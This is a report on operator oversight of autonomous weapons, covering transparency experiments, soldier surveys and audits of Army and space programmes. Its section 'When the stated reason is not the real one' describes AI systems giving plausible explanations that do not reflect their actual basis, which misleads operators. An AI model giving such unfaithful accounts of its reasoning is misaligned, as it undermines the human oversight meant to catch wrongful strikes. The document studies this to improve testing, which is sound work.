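The Army Research Laboratory developed the program RoboLeader to help one person manage a team of robots. In Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, 60 volunteers with an average age of 21 used RoboLeader to guide a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a town. When the convoy neared a possible danger, RoboLeader suggested another route, which the participant accepted or rejected.

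Each participant drove three missions of about half an hour and received 18 suggestions, of which 6 were wrong. Participants could spot the wrong ones using messages from a commander, such as a report that a danger had passed. The same feed also carried messages meant for other units. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation.

Wright and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason for it, and the third saw the suggestion, the reason, and how many hours earlier the information had arrived.

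| What participants saw | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Share of wrong suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 46% |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 81% |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 56% |

Giving the reason cut the average number of wrong acceptances by about two-thirds. The effect is large by the usual standards of psychology (r = 0.55), and chance alone would rarely produce it (p = 0.001). Adding the age of the information then more than doubled wrong acceptances from this lower level (r = 0.43, p = 0.016). Wright and colleagues had predicted this pattern, which makes it more convincing than if they had explained it only afterwards.

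Participants differed from one another in ways the averages don't show. Eight accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight had seen no reasons. Seventeen accepted none, and 15 of those had seen reasons. Even the good explanation, which gave only the reason, may have had a drawback. Participants who saw it and still accepted a wrong suggestion did so in about 6 seconds, compared with about 8 in the other groups. Wright and colleagues suggest this could mean they had thought less about it.

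The extra detail did harm, plausibly either because participants had too much to read or because they didn't know what to make of it. The screen showed the age of a report but didn't help them judge whether, for example, a four-hour-old report of a traffic jam was still worth acting on. Wright and colleagues mention both overload and ambiguity, and the experiment can't separate them. The distinction matters to a designer, who would remove the age to reduce overload but explain it to reduce ambiguity.

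An experiment by Rovira and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues describe, gives some support to the ambiguity explanation. Rovira's display also used the age of information, but combined it with other factors into green, yellow or red marks for reliability. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people who had these marks than among people who didn't. This support is limited because the two experiments used different tasks. A better test would repeat the RoboLeader experiment with a group whose screen marks a report as "probably out of date" instead of giving its age in hours.

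In the first RoboLeader experiment, participants knew nothing about conditions on the suggested route, except that it was at least as safe as the original. In a second experiment, the map showed possible dangers on both routes. Access to RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more. Wright and colleagues concluded that information about the surroundings strongly affects whether people use such software properly and may offset some of the harm from a confusing explanation.

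For the loitering munition in earlier sections, this suggests that a better view of the area around the target may be more useful than another line explaining the software's reasoning. A programme that can fund only one should test both in a simulator first. The American directive's phrase "transparent feedback on system status" could lead the programme to consider only the explanation.

### What the reviews add

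Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched 1,575 papers and found 17 experimental studies that met their criteria. Nine had military settings, and the others included air traffic control, driving and nuclear power. The effects of transparency depended on the operator's task.

| Task | Performance | Workload |
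|---|---|---|
| Answer the software's proposals (6 studies) | More accurate in most studies that measured it | No change |
| Supervise and take over when necessary (5 studies) | Mostly better, but worse in one experiment | Often lower, but higher in one study |
| Only monitor (6 studies) | Rarely measured, with no clear benefit | Mixed |

*Accuracy.* No study in van de Merwe and colleagues' review reported that transparency made people's decisions on proposals less accurate. However, the review excluded technical reports, and the RoboLeader experiments appeared in one. A designer who read only the review would miss a clear warning from those experiments that adding more explanation can undo the benefit gained from a smaller amount.

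*Response time.* Among the studies in which people answered proposals, they answered faster with more transparency in two, more slowly in one and at about the same speed in another. Mixed results aren't surprising, since an explanation takes time to read but can save the operator from looking for the same facts elsewhere. Whether it saves time overall probably depends on whether she would have checked those facts anyway. An operator who used to accept proposals without checking should take longer, which would be an improvement.

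Only two studies recorded an increase in workload. In one, participants' eyes rested longer on a screen that had more symbols. In the other, people reported more physical effort, apparently because they had more text to read. The lack of an effect in the other studies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and a small study can easily miss a modest increase. Even Wright and colleagues, with 60 participants, planned for only an 83% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect.

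The review did not cover trust. The experiments with several vehicles suggest that people trust software more when they can see its reasons, and that also showing them its uncertainty does not increase trust further. Neither result shows whether the trust was deserved, so testers should treat trust ratings as secondary to the number of acceptances and rejections.

Meta-analyses have not settled whether transparency helps operators. Reviews and meta-analyses, including *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), have linked transparency with more accurate use of automation, without increasing decision time or perceived workload. But a separate meta-analysis of ten studies could not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. The studies are few and their tasks differ widely, so the result depends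 heavily on which ones analysts include.

The best evidence from professionals comes from nuclear power. Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments with licensed control-room operators in a full-scale simulator in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019). In two of them, the screens showed the automation's activity next to the equipment it controlled. Operators responded faster to faults, detected more of them and found the work less complex. In the other, automation ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays explained its actions. Operators gained nothing from these displays and became worse at noticing when something was going wrong. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to watch both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays distracted them.

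This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of display position, because the automation changed too. It is still a useful warning for weapon designers, who could easily add an explanation panel beside the video after the main screen is finished. While an operator reads why the software chose a vehicle, she isn't watching the video and could miss a family walking towards the vehicle. A label on the video itself would at least keep her looking at it.

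Researchers also disagree about how to measure whether people understand the situation. Some pause the simulator and ask factual questions, while others ask people to rate their own awareness. In one helicopter and drone experiment, transparency improved answers to the factual questions but not the self-ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that the ratings measure confidence more than awareness. A test report with only operators' self-ratings is therefore weak evidence that a display works.

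### Some operators benefit more than others

In a more recent experiment, reported in *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), greater transparency helped participants with better control of their attention use automation more accurately, but did not help those with poorer control. This fits the second RoboLeader experiment, in which differences between individuals influenced the results more than the explanations did.

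An average can then be misleading. If half the operators reject 20 percentage points more of the wrong targets and the other half do not improve, the average gain of 10 points matches neither group. A programme that tests a display on its most experienced crew could report a gain that most units will not get. The acceptance test should include a normal range of operators and report the results of the weaker half separately. It should probably also include tired operators. The experiment compared people with stable differences in attention, so it does not prove that exhausted operators lose the benefit, but it gives testers a good reason to check.

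Knowledge of AI also seems to affect how much people trust it, though not linearly. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national security task identifying aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most.

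This finding should concern armies, because a short introductory course might give operators the wrong amount of knowledge. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew, and perhaps in much else, and did not train anyone, so their experiment cannot show what a course would do. Their participants were also members of the public, who had no professional experience of identifying aircraft and no responsibility for the result.

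### From the laboratory to combat

Twelve of the 17 studies in the review used people without expertise in the task, mostly students or local residents. Four used experts, who were nuclear operators, airline pilots and ordinary drivers. None of the studies reported using serving military operators. Soldiers might do better than students because they can recognise a rocket launcher and know what a commander is likely to want, or they might do worse if they have learned that questioning a recommendation annoys their superiors.

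Laboratory conditions are also easier than those in the field. RoboLeader's users had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, after which the simulation paused until they had decided. On average, they took about 7.5 to 8 seconds to reject a wrong suggestion. A munition flying at 100 metres a second would cover about 750 to 800 metres in that time. Participants who were one standard deviation slower than average needed nearly 11 seconds, more than the 10 seconds in the sample requirement for the munition. The experimenters also excluded three people who fell asleep during their sessions, which is reasonable in a study of explanations, but an army has to design for drowsy operators too.

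The biggest difference may be how often the software is wrong. A third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong, so participants had good reason to check every one. Suppose instead that a targeting program makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. If operators rejected wrong proposals as often as the RoboLeader group that saw only the suggestion and reason, they would approve about 4 of the 20, compared with about 11 if they saw no reasons. But the more reliable automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when it fails, which researchers call the automation conundrum. An operator who has approved 49 good proposals in a row will probably read the explanation of the fiftieth less carefully than a student in the experiment who had recently caught a mistake. Accident investigators have raised a related concern about crews' trust in the Patriot air-defence system.

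Vigilant operators also look overcautious when the system's errors are rare. Suppose the operator rejects 16 of the 20 wrong proposals and 5% of the 980 right ones. She has rejected 49 good proposals to stop 16 bad ones, so three-quarters of her rejections are mistakes. A commander who reviews the figures may tell her to trust the system more, even though she is preventing most of the wrongful attacks. Whether he is right depends on how much worse it is to strike a civilian vehicle than to miss a launcher, which counts of acceptances and rejections don't measure.

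Short sessions cannot show how operators behave after months with a reliable system. At RoboLeader's rate of six suggestions every half hour, a system that is wrong 2% of the time would take about 25 hours to make six mistakes. An army could study this cheaply by hiding wrong proposals in routine simulator training and recording whether crews reject fewer of them as the months pass. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert.

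These experiments did not test deliberate deception. RoboLeader's mistakes were accidents, whereas an enemy uses a decoy to cause a particular mistake. If the screen shows that the software identified a launcher by its tubes and engine heat, the enemy can build a decoy with tubes and a heater. The explanation would then be accurate, and an operator who checked it carefully would be more convinced than one who had not. Testers should therefore include decoys that match the reasons on the screen, and see whether operators who get explanations mistake them for real launchers more often.

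### When the stated reason is not the real one

In the RoboLeader experiments, the researchers wrote both the suggestions and the reasons, so the reasons always matched the suggestions. Modern target-recognition software learns from examples, so engineers have to reconstruct its reasons, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the result. A language model can also produce fluent reasons that had little to do with its answer. Experiments with scripted explanations show how people use good reasons, but not what happens when the reasons are wrong.

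Suppose most of the launchers in a model's training images were on muddy forest tracks, and the model relies partly on the mud to identify them. It then mistakes a tractor on a muddy farm track for a launcher, and the explanation highlights the vehicle's outline. The operator agrees that the outline looks like a launcher and accepts the proposal to attack. She would have been more careful if the screen had shown no explanation, or one that included the mud.

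Engineers can check for misleading explanations before any operator sees the display. They can remove the tubes from a picture of a launcher and run the model again. If its confidence stays at 87%, the tubes were probably not the reason, even if the explanation cites them. They can also keep the vehicle and replace the mud with tarmac. If confidence falls sharply, the explanation omits something the operator needed. A requirement might set a minimum share of test images in which altering the feature cited in the explanation changes the result. Passing would not prove that the explanation is complete, because engineers can only test the alternatives they think of.

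A simpler protection is to show the operator reasons she can check for herself. In Daronnat (2022), *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. For the munition, "four tubes on the rear, engine hot, no people within 50 metres" would be a description, and "high-priority target, engage" a prescription. The operator can compare the description with the video and see that the "tubes" are a rolled-up tarpaulin, even if the model never used them in its decision. This works only if the image is clear enough and she has time to look, so the requirement for an explanation should also specify what she must be able to check it against and how long she will have.

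## What soldiers and officers say they need

Most participants in the transparency experiments were students. Surveys have reached many more military personnel, because it is easier for an army to distribute questionnaires than to send crews to a laboratory. The answers show what prospective users say they want and what would put them off, which may differ from what they would do with an actual weapon.

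### Australian cadets and four kinds of robot

Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. They described four degrees of autonomy and asked how willing the trainees would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission".

When a human controlled every function, 3% of trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a robot, and 6% were when the robot performed some preprogrammed functions on its own. For a robot that could make preprogrammed decisions about force in a defined area, 52% were willing or somewhat willing. Willingness was lowest for a robot that could apply force independently. Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would not deploy with it, but their figures for each service (42% of navy, 48% of army and 50% of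 air force trainees) average about 47%. The majority they describe presumably includes people who were unsure.

Seven trainees were flatly unwilling to serve even with the robot under full human control. The Australian forces already use remotely operated gun turrets that fit this description, so Galliott and Wyatt suspect that the way a question describes a machine affects the answer.

Among the possible risks, 86% of trainees called the accuracy of targeting important, 83% safety, 76% the loss of human control and 59% accountability. Between 83% and 89% considered it important that robots might reduce harm to their own forces, allies and civilians, but fewer than 12% said the same of enemy fighters. Galliott and Wyatt call this a warning sign and recommend more ethics training. The laws of war protect enemy soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, so requirements based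 only on what these trainees rated highly might not include a check that an operator can see when someone is surrendering.

Galliott and Wyatt's questionnaire also listed design features, including ways to confirm that the robot has understood a command and to see its confidence in the decisions behind its actions. Almost anyone would say yes to both, so it would be more useful to ask trainees how much battery life or speed they would give up for these features.

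### What changes an officer's trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports on a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He asked them to imagine a large war against a peer adversary in which the Army adopts a new AI technology. Each officer rated their trust in nine randomly generated versions of the technology. The versions differed in nine features, so officers had to weigh the features against each other, and Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed the rating.

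| Change in the technology | Change in trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

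Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, partly because Lushenko varied the number so widely. Full autonomy lowered trust, but average trust in fully autonomous versions was still 0.59, slightly above the midpoint. Trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. The officers also trusted manual operation less than shared control, so they seem to have wanted both the machine's help and human supervision. One officer wanted any strike system without an accountable human to be more than 95% accurate.

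Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario describes a technology the Army uses in a war, which sounds more like a battlefield system. None of the nine features concerned what the user could see, so the experiment cannot show whether officers would trust a weapon more if it displayed the reasons for its decisions.

The sample was also small, with nearly 100 usable responses from officers who were easy to reach. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) extends the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in American university officer training. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate versions, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. A programme office that consulted only these cadets could correctly cite the views of future users as grounds for relaxing its accuracy requirement.

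Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve weapons they do not trust. A sponsor's signature on a user agreement is therefore weak evidence that the crews would rely on the system.

### What soldiers asked the engineers for

The US Army's armaments centre has asked soldiers more directly what its engineers should build. For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues questioned a mostly American group after field exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024. Eighty-eight people answered free-text questions about fully autonomous lethal weapons, and 140 rated statements about battlefield robots. Two other groups, of 22 and 10, said how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output.

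Some respondents would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, while others would let it identify and attack targets. They wanted such a weapon to distinguish targets from everything else, and to show its status, its output and how it reached that output. They also wanted operators and commanders to be able to control it throughout an attack and to have an emergency stop. The soldiers wanted to know how often it had succeeded and failed in similar missions, and to see test results from people with no stake in the product.

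These requests support much of what researchers have proposed for interfaces, but the numbers soldiers gave are harder to use. In the free-text answers, soldiers asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100%. But the 22 soldiers who considered particular targets would act, on average, when the AI reported 70–80% confidence. If the reported confidence is accurate, a soldier who acts at 75% will be wrong one time in four. Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the questions covered several stages of an attack, and soldiers can tolerate more mistakes when deciding where to look than when deciding whether to fire.

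The answers on workload also conflict. Soldiers expected autonomous weapons to reduce their work, but some thought they would have to stay close to the weapon and watch it more carefully to make sure it was working.

Opinions can also change faster than a weapon programme can. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025. Many said they could rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield if the system was well tested, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. In autumn 2025, most of those who commented on limiting AI to routine tasks wanted to use it as widely as possible, because they thought limits would give the enemy an advantage. Turunen and Keinonen had told respondents to assume that the law allowed each use and that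 other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed two common reasons for caution.

### The AutoPractices project

Researchers on AutoPractices, a European project led by the political scientist Ingvild Bode, asked people how to preserve human agency rather than whether they would accept a particular machine. The researchers define agency as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system will do, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that affects the system's use.

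Between October 2024 and March 2025 they collected answers to eight open questions and held interviews. They grouped the answers into eight themes and discussed a draft at two workshops. The 47 participants included current and former military personnel, lawyers, engineers, academics and people from civil society. According to the Center for War Studies, they proposed:

- ways for users to check a system's output against other sources and challenge it;
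- limits on the speed of operations, with exceptions for emergencies such as a fast incoming missile;
- contracts that let users demand free modifications if changes in a system's performance reduce human control;
- a time limit on how long a unit can use a system before testers examine it again;
- a working culture in which people can report their own mistakes.

The contract clause could help operators a lot, since a supplier is more likely to fix a reported problem if it has already agreed to pay for the repair. But only one participant proposed the clause, and the researchers do not say how many people supported each proposal or how many participants were military. They also chose people for their expertise and gave them the definition of agency in advance, so it is less surprising that the answers favour time for reflection, and a random sample of tired operators might favour it less.

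*Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2026) presents the project's toolkit for policymakers, developers and users. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes the participants as co-creators who also help to publicise the toolkit. The toolkit is best read as considered advice from people who know the field. Someone still has to test whether, for example, giving operators a way to challenge the software leads them to catch more wrong targets.

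### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were hurt, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

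Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, because a person knows things about the context that software doesn't. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier considers the child's behaviour and the social setting as well as the shape in the image. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

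This single case shows that an experienced leader can be wrong when all his sources agree, but not how often this happens or whether software would have done better. It is also awkward evidence for Ramos's conclusion, because the judgement that failed was human. The example of the child supports that conclusion better, although only a test could show how well soldiers read such scenes.

The case suggests that a display combining reports should show which ones rest on the same original information. Snipers who know from the radio that the enemy is close may expect to see enemies, so the three sources may not have been independent. If three independent sources are each wrong one time in ten, all three will be wrong together only one time in a thousand, but if the second and third simply follow the first, all three will be wrong one time in ten.

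### When users ask for less work

Operators have good reasons to want less work and faster action, but some of the work they would like to lose is the checking that makes their judgement valuable. These surveys and interviews therefore don't justify simply building whatever users ask for.

Suppose an operator reviews 60 proposed targets an hour at 40 seconds each, which takes 40 minutes. She asks for a button that approves all proposals above 90% confidence. If 45 of the 60 qualify and approving them takes a minute, her work falls to 11 minutes. If 95% of those 45 are correct, about two wrong targets will be approved without review. She might instead ask for software that copies the coordinates she now types, which could save 15 seconds per target while she still checks each one.

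Both requests would probably appear on a questionnaire as "reduce workload". The operator may well prefer the button, because she notices the effort of checking every target, while the harm from a wrong approval falls mostly on others. Usability ratings have a similar weakness. In the earlier experiment, people found a display of uncertainty less usable but made better decisions with it.

Respondents may also never have used anything like the system they are asked about. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that researchers should in future ask about particular weapons that soldiers have just operated or at least seen demonstrated, because respondents tend to speculate when questions are abstract. Even experienced users may want different things in different situations. Lushenko describes earlier research by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft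 to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Some drone operators disputed this finding.

Respondents may also differ from the people who will use the weapon. The Finnish respondents had served for roughly 10 to 15 years, but in a war they would command many reservists who had trained as conscripts for less than a year. A career officer might want a detailed map with a dozen settings, while a reservist who last saw the system four years ago needs controls she can remember. Volunteers may be keener on new equipment than conscripts. None of these researchers set out to study conscripts, so it's unclear how far the results apply to them.

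### Finding out what users need

Designers should still involve users, who know about conditions that designers miss. The soldiers in Mezzacappa and colleagues' survey worried about weight, weather, battery life and network connections, and judged the weapon as a whole instead of its AI alone. They were right to do so, because an operator whose tablet runs out of power after three hours loses her abort command just as she would if the link were jammed. Designers should treat what users say as a reason to investigate further, using methods that depend less on stated preferences.

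In a task analysis, a specialist breaks a job into steps and records what a person needs for each one. For example, to abort an attack on a vehicle, an operator must notice a family nearby, judge whether they will leave in time, decide whether to abort, and press the control. Listing these steps shows that a batch-approval button removes the step of noticing the family, while automatic copying of coordinates removes only typing.

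Observation reveals habits that users don't think to mention, or would rather not. A crew may routinely silence an alarm that sounds 30 times a night and no longer notice doing it. Researchers can film an exercise and rebuild the terrain in a simulator, so that other crews face the same problem. They should watch long enough that people stop performing for the camera.

Prototypes give users something concrete to judge. *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023) describes a trial in which Australian cadets used Athena AI, an existing vision system that identified vehicles, people and the objects they carried as they approached a checkpoint. The Australian Army Research Centre describes work by another Australian team, in which participants made choices in battlefield scenarios and answered open-ended questions immediately afterwards. This lets researchers compare participants' choices with the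 reasons they gave.

The most useful trial would record both what crews prefer and how well they perform. Suppose crews try two screens and prefer the first because it is less tiring, but catch 12 of 20 wrong targets with it and 17 with the second. The programme could then try to make the second screen less tiring, or at least choose the first knowing that crews would catch fewer wrong targets with it.

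### Civilians are not users

All these methods start with the people who work with the weapon and leave out the civilians near its targets. The cadets and officers said they cared about civilians, but caring about them does not provide their consent or their knowledge of the area. One officer in Lushenko's survey would accept civilian deaths if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers, but the civilians would probably choose a different ratio.

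Opinion polls do not fill this gap. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Most respondents probably have not lived under attack from such weapons. People who have lived under attack could help a programme recognise ordinary behaviour that looks suspicious from above, such as irrigating fields at night or sleeping on roofs in summer.

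An army cannot easily interview the residents of a future battlefield without revealing its plans, but it can talk to refugees, aid workers and survivors of earlier wars, and use their accounts to write test scenes. The AutoPractices participants similarly suggested that people who can assess a system's social effects should take part in testing. Some interviewees would no doubt ask the army not to build the weapon. A requirements writer has no authority to grant that request, but she can pass it on to the officials who do, and can still include civilians, such as a family on a roof, in the test scenes.

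## Audits and tests of military programmes

Auditors can check whether a programme changed its design after users complained, which surveys of soldiers cannot show. The best-documented American example is the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), an Army headset that shows soldiers maps, messages and images from thermal and low-light sensors. The Army consulted soldiers about the headset for years and bought almost 10,000 before deciding to put them in storage.

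### A headset that soldiers helped to design

The Army gave Microsoft the contract for the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset for soldiers, in 2018 and called its approach "soldier-centered design". Soldiers tried successive versions in field trials, answered surveys and suggested changes. The Office of Inspector General, the Department of Defense's internal watchdog, examined the programme after the fourth large trial. Its *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) reported that the Army had used the surveys to improve the headset but had never set a minimum level of user acceptance, such as the share of soldiers who had to be satisfied before production. The audit warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use, or might not use as intended.

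The auditors recommended that the Army require all its programmes to define acceptable levels, set levels for the headset before its next trial, and confirm before production that the headset had met them. The Army rejected the requirement for all programmes. For the headset, it offered only to "explain" its measures, which the auditors considered insufficient, but it agreed to the check before production. That check could not be done without defined levels, so the auditors listed all three recommendations as unresolved.

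The Army called the warning about waste "inflammatory", according to FedScoop's *Army's futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B*. It pointed out that $21.88 billion was the most it could spend under the contract over ten years, including sales to other services and foreign governments. It also argued that acceptance is hard to measure objectively, because soldiers' ratings depend on fatigue, weather and familiarity with their old equipment. Soldiers had at first disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses. The Army believed soldiers' opinions should guide design but not decide whether production goes ahead. Defense Daily reported that Christine Wormuth, then Army secretary, told senators the auditors had overstated the risk that soldiers would not use the headset.

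The Army was right about the money, as it spent about $1.8 billion, roughly a twelfth of the auditors' figure. Its point about unpopular inventions is also fair, and fits the earlier experiment in which people disliked a display that improved their decisions. But the auditors asked only for levels that each programme could set for itself, and performance tests can show whether soldiers are merely resisting something new. In 2022 the Pentagon's testing office found that soldiers hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly with the first version of the headset than with their existing equipment, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*. Some also had headaches, eye strain and motion sickness.

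An acceptance level would have needed careful design. Suppose the Army had required 70% of soldiers to prefer the headset to their current goggles after two weeks of use. In a trial with 40 soldiers, 28 would be enough to pass, but the true share across the force could plausibly be between 55% and 82%. The Army would need a larger trial or a higher pass mark, and a separate test of how well soldiers shot. Funding for the purchase would also have to depend on meeting the level.

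### What became of the headset

The Army bought 5,000 of the first version of its IVAS headset in 2022 and 5,000 of the second in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026). It planned to test a third version, 1.2, with soldiers in April 2025. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports that the Army cancelled the assessment and does not intend to test, produce or field any version. Also in April 2025, the Army let the technology company Anduril take over Microsoft's contract.

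The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the programme in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* of July 2026. GAO found that the second version had gone into production without an operational test, and that version 1.2 had not adequately addressed users' complaints about poor performance in low light and the weight on their helmets. An Army spokeswoman, however, told Task & Purpose that version 1.2 had improved low-light performance and reliability sufficiently but cost too much to produce in large numbers. The cancelled assessment would have helped to settle this disagreement.

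GAO gave the headset programme full marks for collecting user feedback at the start and at the end. It also concluded that, because the programme had not built that feedback into the design, users found the headset less useful than their old equipment. An audit that checked only whether users had been consulted would therefore have passed the programme. A better audit would pick ten complaints at random from the trial records and trace each one to a design change or a signed decision not to make one.

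In her testimony to Congress, *Statement of Ms. Carmen Malone, Assistant Inspector General for Audit*, Malone (2026) blamed rapidly changing requirements for pushing the Army towards immature technology. But a programme that responds to every trial will also change its requirements often. The Army could have kept a few requirements fixed, such as a weight limit and a rule that soldiers must shoot at least as well as before, and changed the rest in response to trials.

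Anduril and Rivet are building prototypes of a successor under contracts worth $159 million and $195 million. According to CRS, Congress may want to require acceptance assessments for it. Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army’s SBMC Program* reports that a House subcommittee has proposed a GAO review of how the Army is buying the system.

### Four space programmes

GAO's *DOD Space Acquisitions* (2019) had already found similar problems in software that runs satellites or uses their data. The audit covered JMS, which tracks objects in orbit; OCX, which was to control the GPS satellites; SBIRS, which detects missile launches; and MUOS, which carries military communications. The auditors used four criteria from law and defence policy to compare what each programme had planned with what it did.

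| Programme | Users involved early | Users involved throughout | Users tried working software | Feedback built into later versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JMS | Planned, not done | Planned, not done | No | Planned, not done |
| OCX | Yes | Planned, partly done | Only after years | Planned, not done consistently |
| SBIRS | Not planned | Planned, partly done | Only after years | Planned, not done consistently |
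| MUOS | Not planned | Not planned | No | Not planned |

JMS had the most detailed plan. Its managers were to meet users within four weeks of starting iterative development and every two to four weeks after that. The first recorded meeting took place more than a year after development began, and later meetings were sometimes more than six months apart. Officials told GAO that few users were available and that operational duties came first. At the meetings, users saw drawings and designs. When they tried the software, four years into development, it did not work as they needed. In March 2016 they had raised eight problems with the function that predicts collisions in orbit, and in 2018 they said these problems remained.

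The Air Force cut short a 2018 user evaluation of JMS because the system performed so poorly, according to *Vignette 6*, a critique of the programme's management. The colonel in charge of JMS's successor told SpaceNews that the Air Force had already begun to fix the problems GAO described. She said her engineers were releasing small applications, asking users about them and adjusting the next version.

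Users and the contractor told GAO that the MUOS programme office kept them apart during development because it feared that direct contact would change the requirements. This protected the schedule at first, but users later listed 128 functions that the programme had to address before they would accept the system. To save time, the OCX programme dropped "day in the life" events, in which operators would have used the system as they would on an ordinary shift.

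GAO attributed these failures partly to vague policy, which called for user involvement but did not specify its timing, its frequency or how to record the results. The Department of Defense agreed to write more specific guidance. The user agreement in the 2020 software pathway addresses one of the causes by committing operators' time in advance.

GAO chose programmes that already had cost growth or delays linked to software. Without successful programmes for comparison, it could not show how much user involvement would have helped. OCX was the only one of the four to involve users early, but the Space Force cancelled it in April 2026 after more than 13 years and $7 billion, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). The programme also had cybersecurity problems and incomplete engineering, which more meetings with operators would not have solved.

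### What carries over to autonomous weapons

None of these systems is an autonomous weapon. A soldier wearing the headset still chooses targets and fires the rifle, and the space software tracks objects, detects launches or manages satellites and communications. These audits therefore provide no evidence of how well an operator supervises a machine that selects targets.

Busy units do not release their operators for trials, managers cut trials to meet a deadline, and programmes collect complaints without acting on them. These organisational problems could affect a loitering munition just as easily. GAO found a recent example in the Army's hypersonic missile programme, which left soldiers' feedback out of its test findings and later design updates because soldiers had played only a minimal part in the test. By contrast, two companies competing to replace the Stinger anti-aircraft missile have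 had teams of soldiers and Marines try the launcher's controls while the design can still change.

User acceptance is probably a weaker safeguard for an autonomous weapon than for a headset. Soldiers complain at once about a headache or a heavy helmet, but they may like a targeting program that relieves them of checking targets. A required acceptance level for such a weapon would need a second requirement alongside it, such as a minimum share of wrong targets that operators must catch.

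Of these audits, the one most relevant to autonomous weapons covers the MQ-4C Triton, an uncrewed Navy surveillance aircraft. Malone told Congress that the Navy had declared the Triton ready for initial operations despite unresolved problems from testing, then spent $83.1 million refitting two aircraft. Her testimony covers cost and the risk of an intelligence gap, but not the crews who control the aircraft.

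### Testing the system together with its operators

Developmental testing checks whether engineers have built what the requirements describe. Testers can bench-test the munition's radio, run thousands of stored images through its recognition model, and use the contractor's staff as operators. Operational testing checks whether a unit can do its job with the system. The operators should be typical of the people who will use it in war and have normal training. American law largely keeps the contractor's employees out of operational tests of major programmes. The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction on testing, which the headset's auditors cited, encourages rapid programmes to involve operational users early in order to "fly before you buy". In December 2024 the department added a manual, DoDM 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

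The test conditions matter as much as the people taking part. Directive 3000.09 already calls for realistic testing against an enemy who takes countermeasures, so a test of the munition should include jamming, decoys, civilians and poor light. It should also include the rest of the operator's job, such as answering the radio and watching several munitions at night.

Testers should measure several things at once:

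- errors, with wrong approvals and wrong rejections counted separately;
- the time from the first visible sign of a problem until the munition turns away;
- workload, for example with NASA's Task Load Index, which asks people to rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration;
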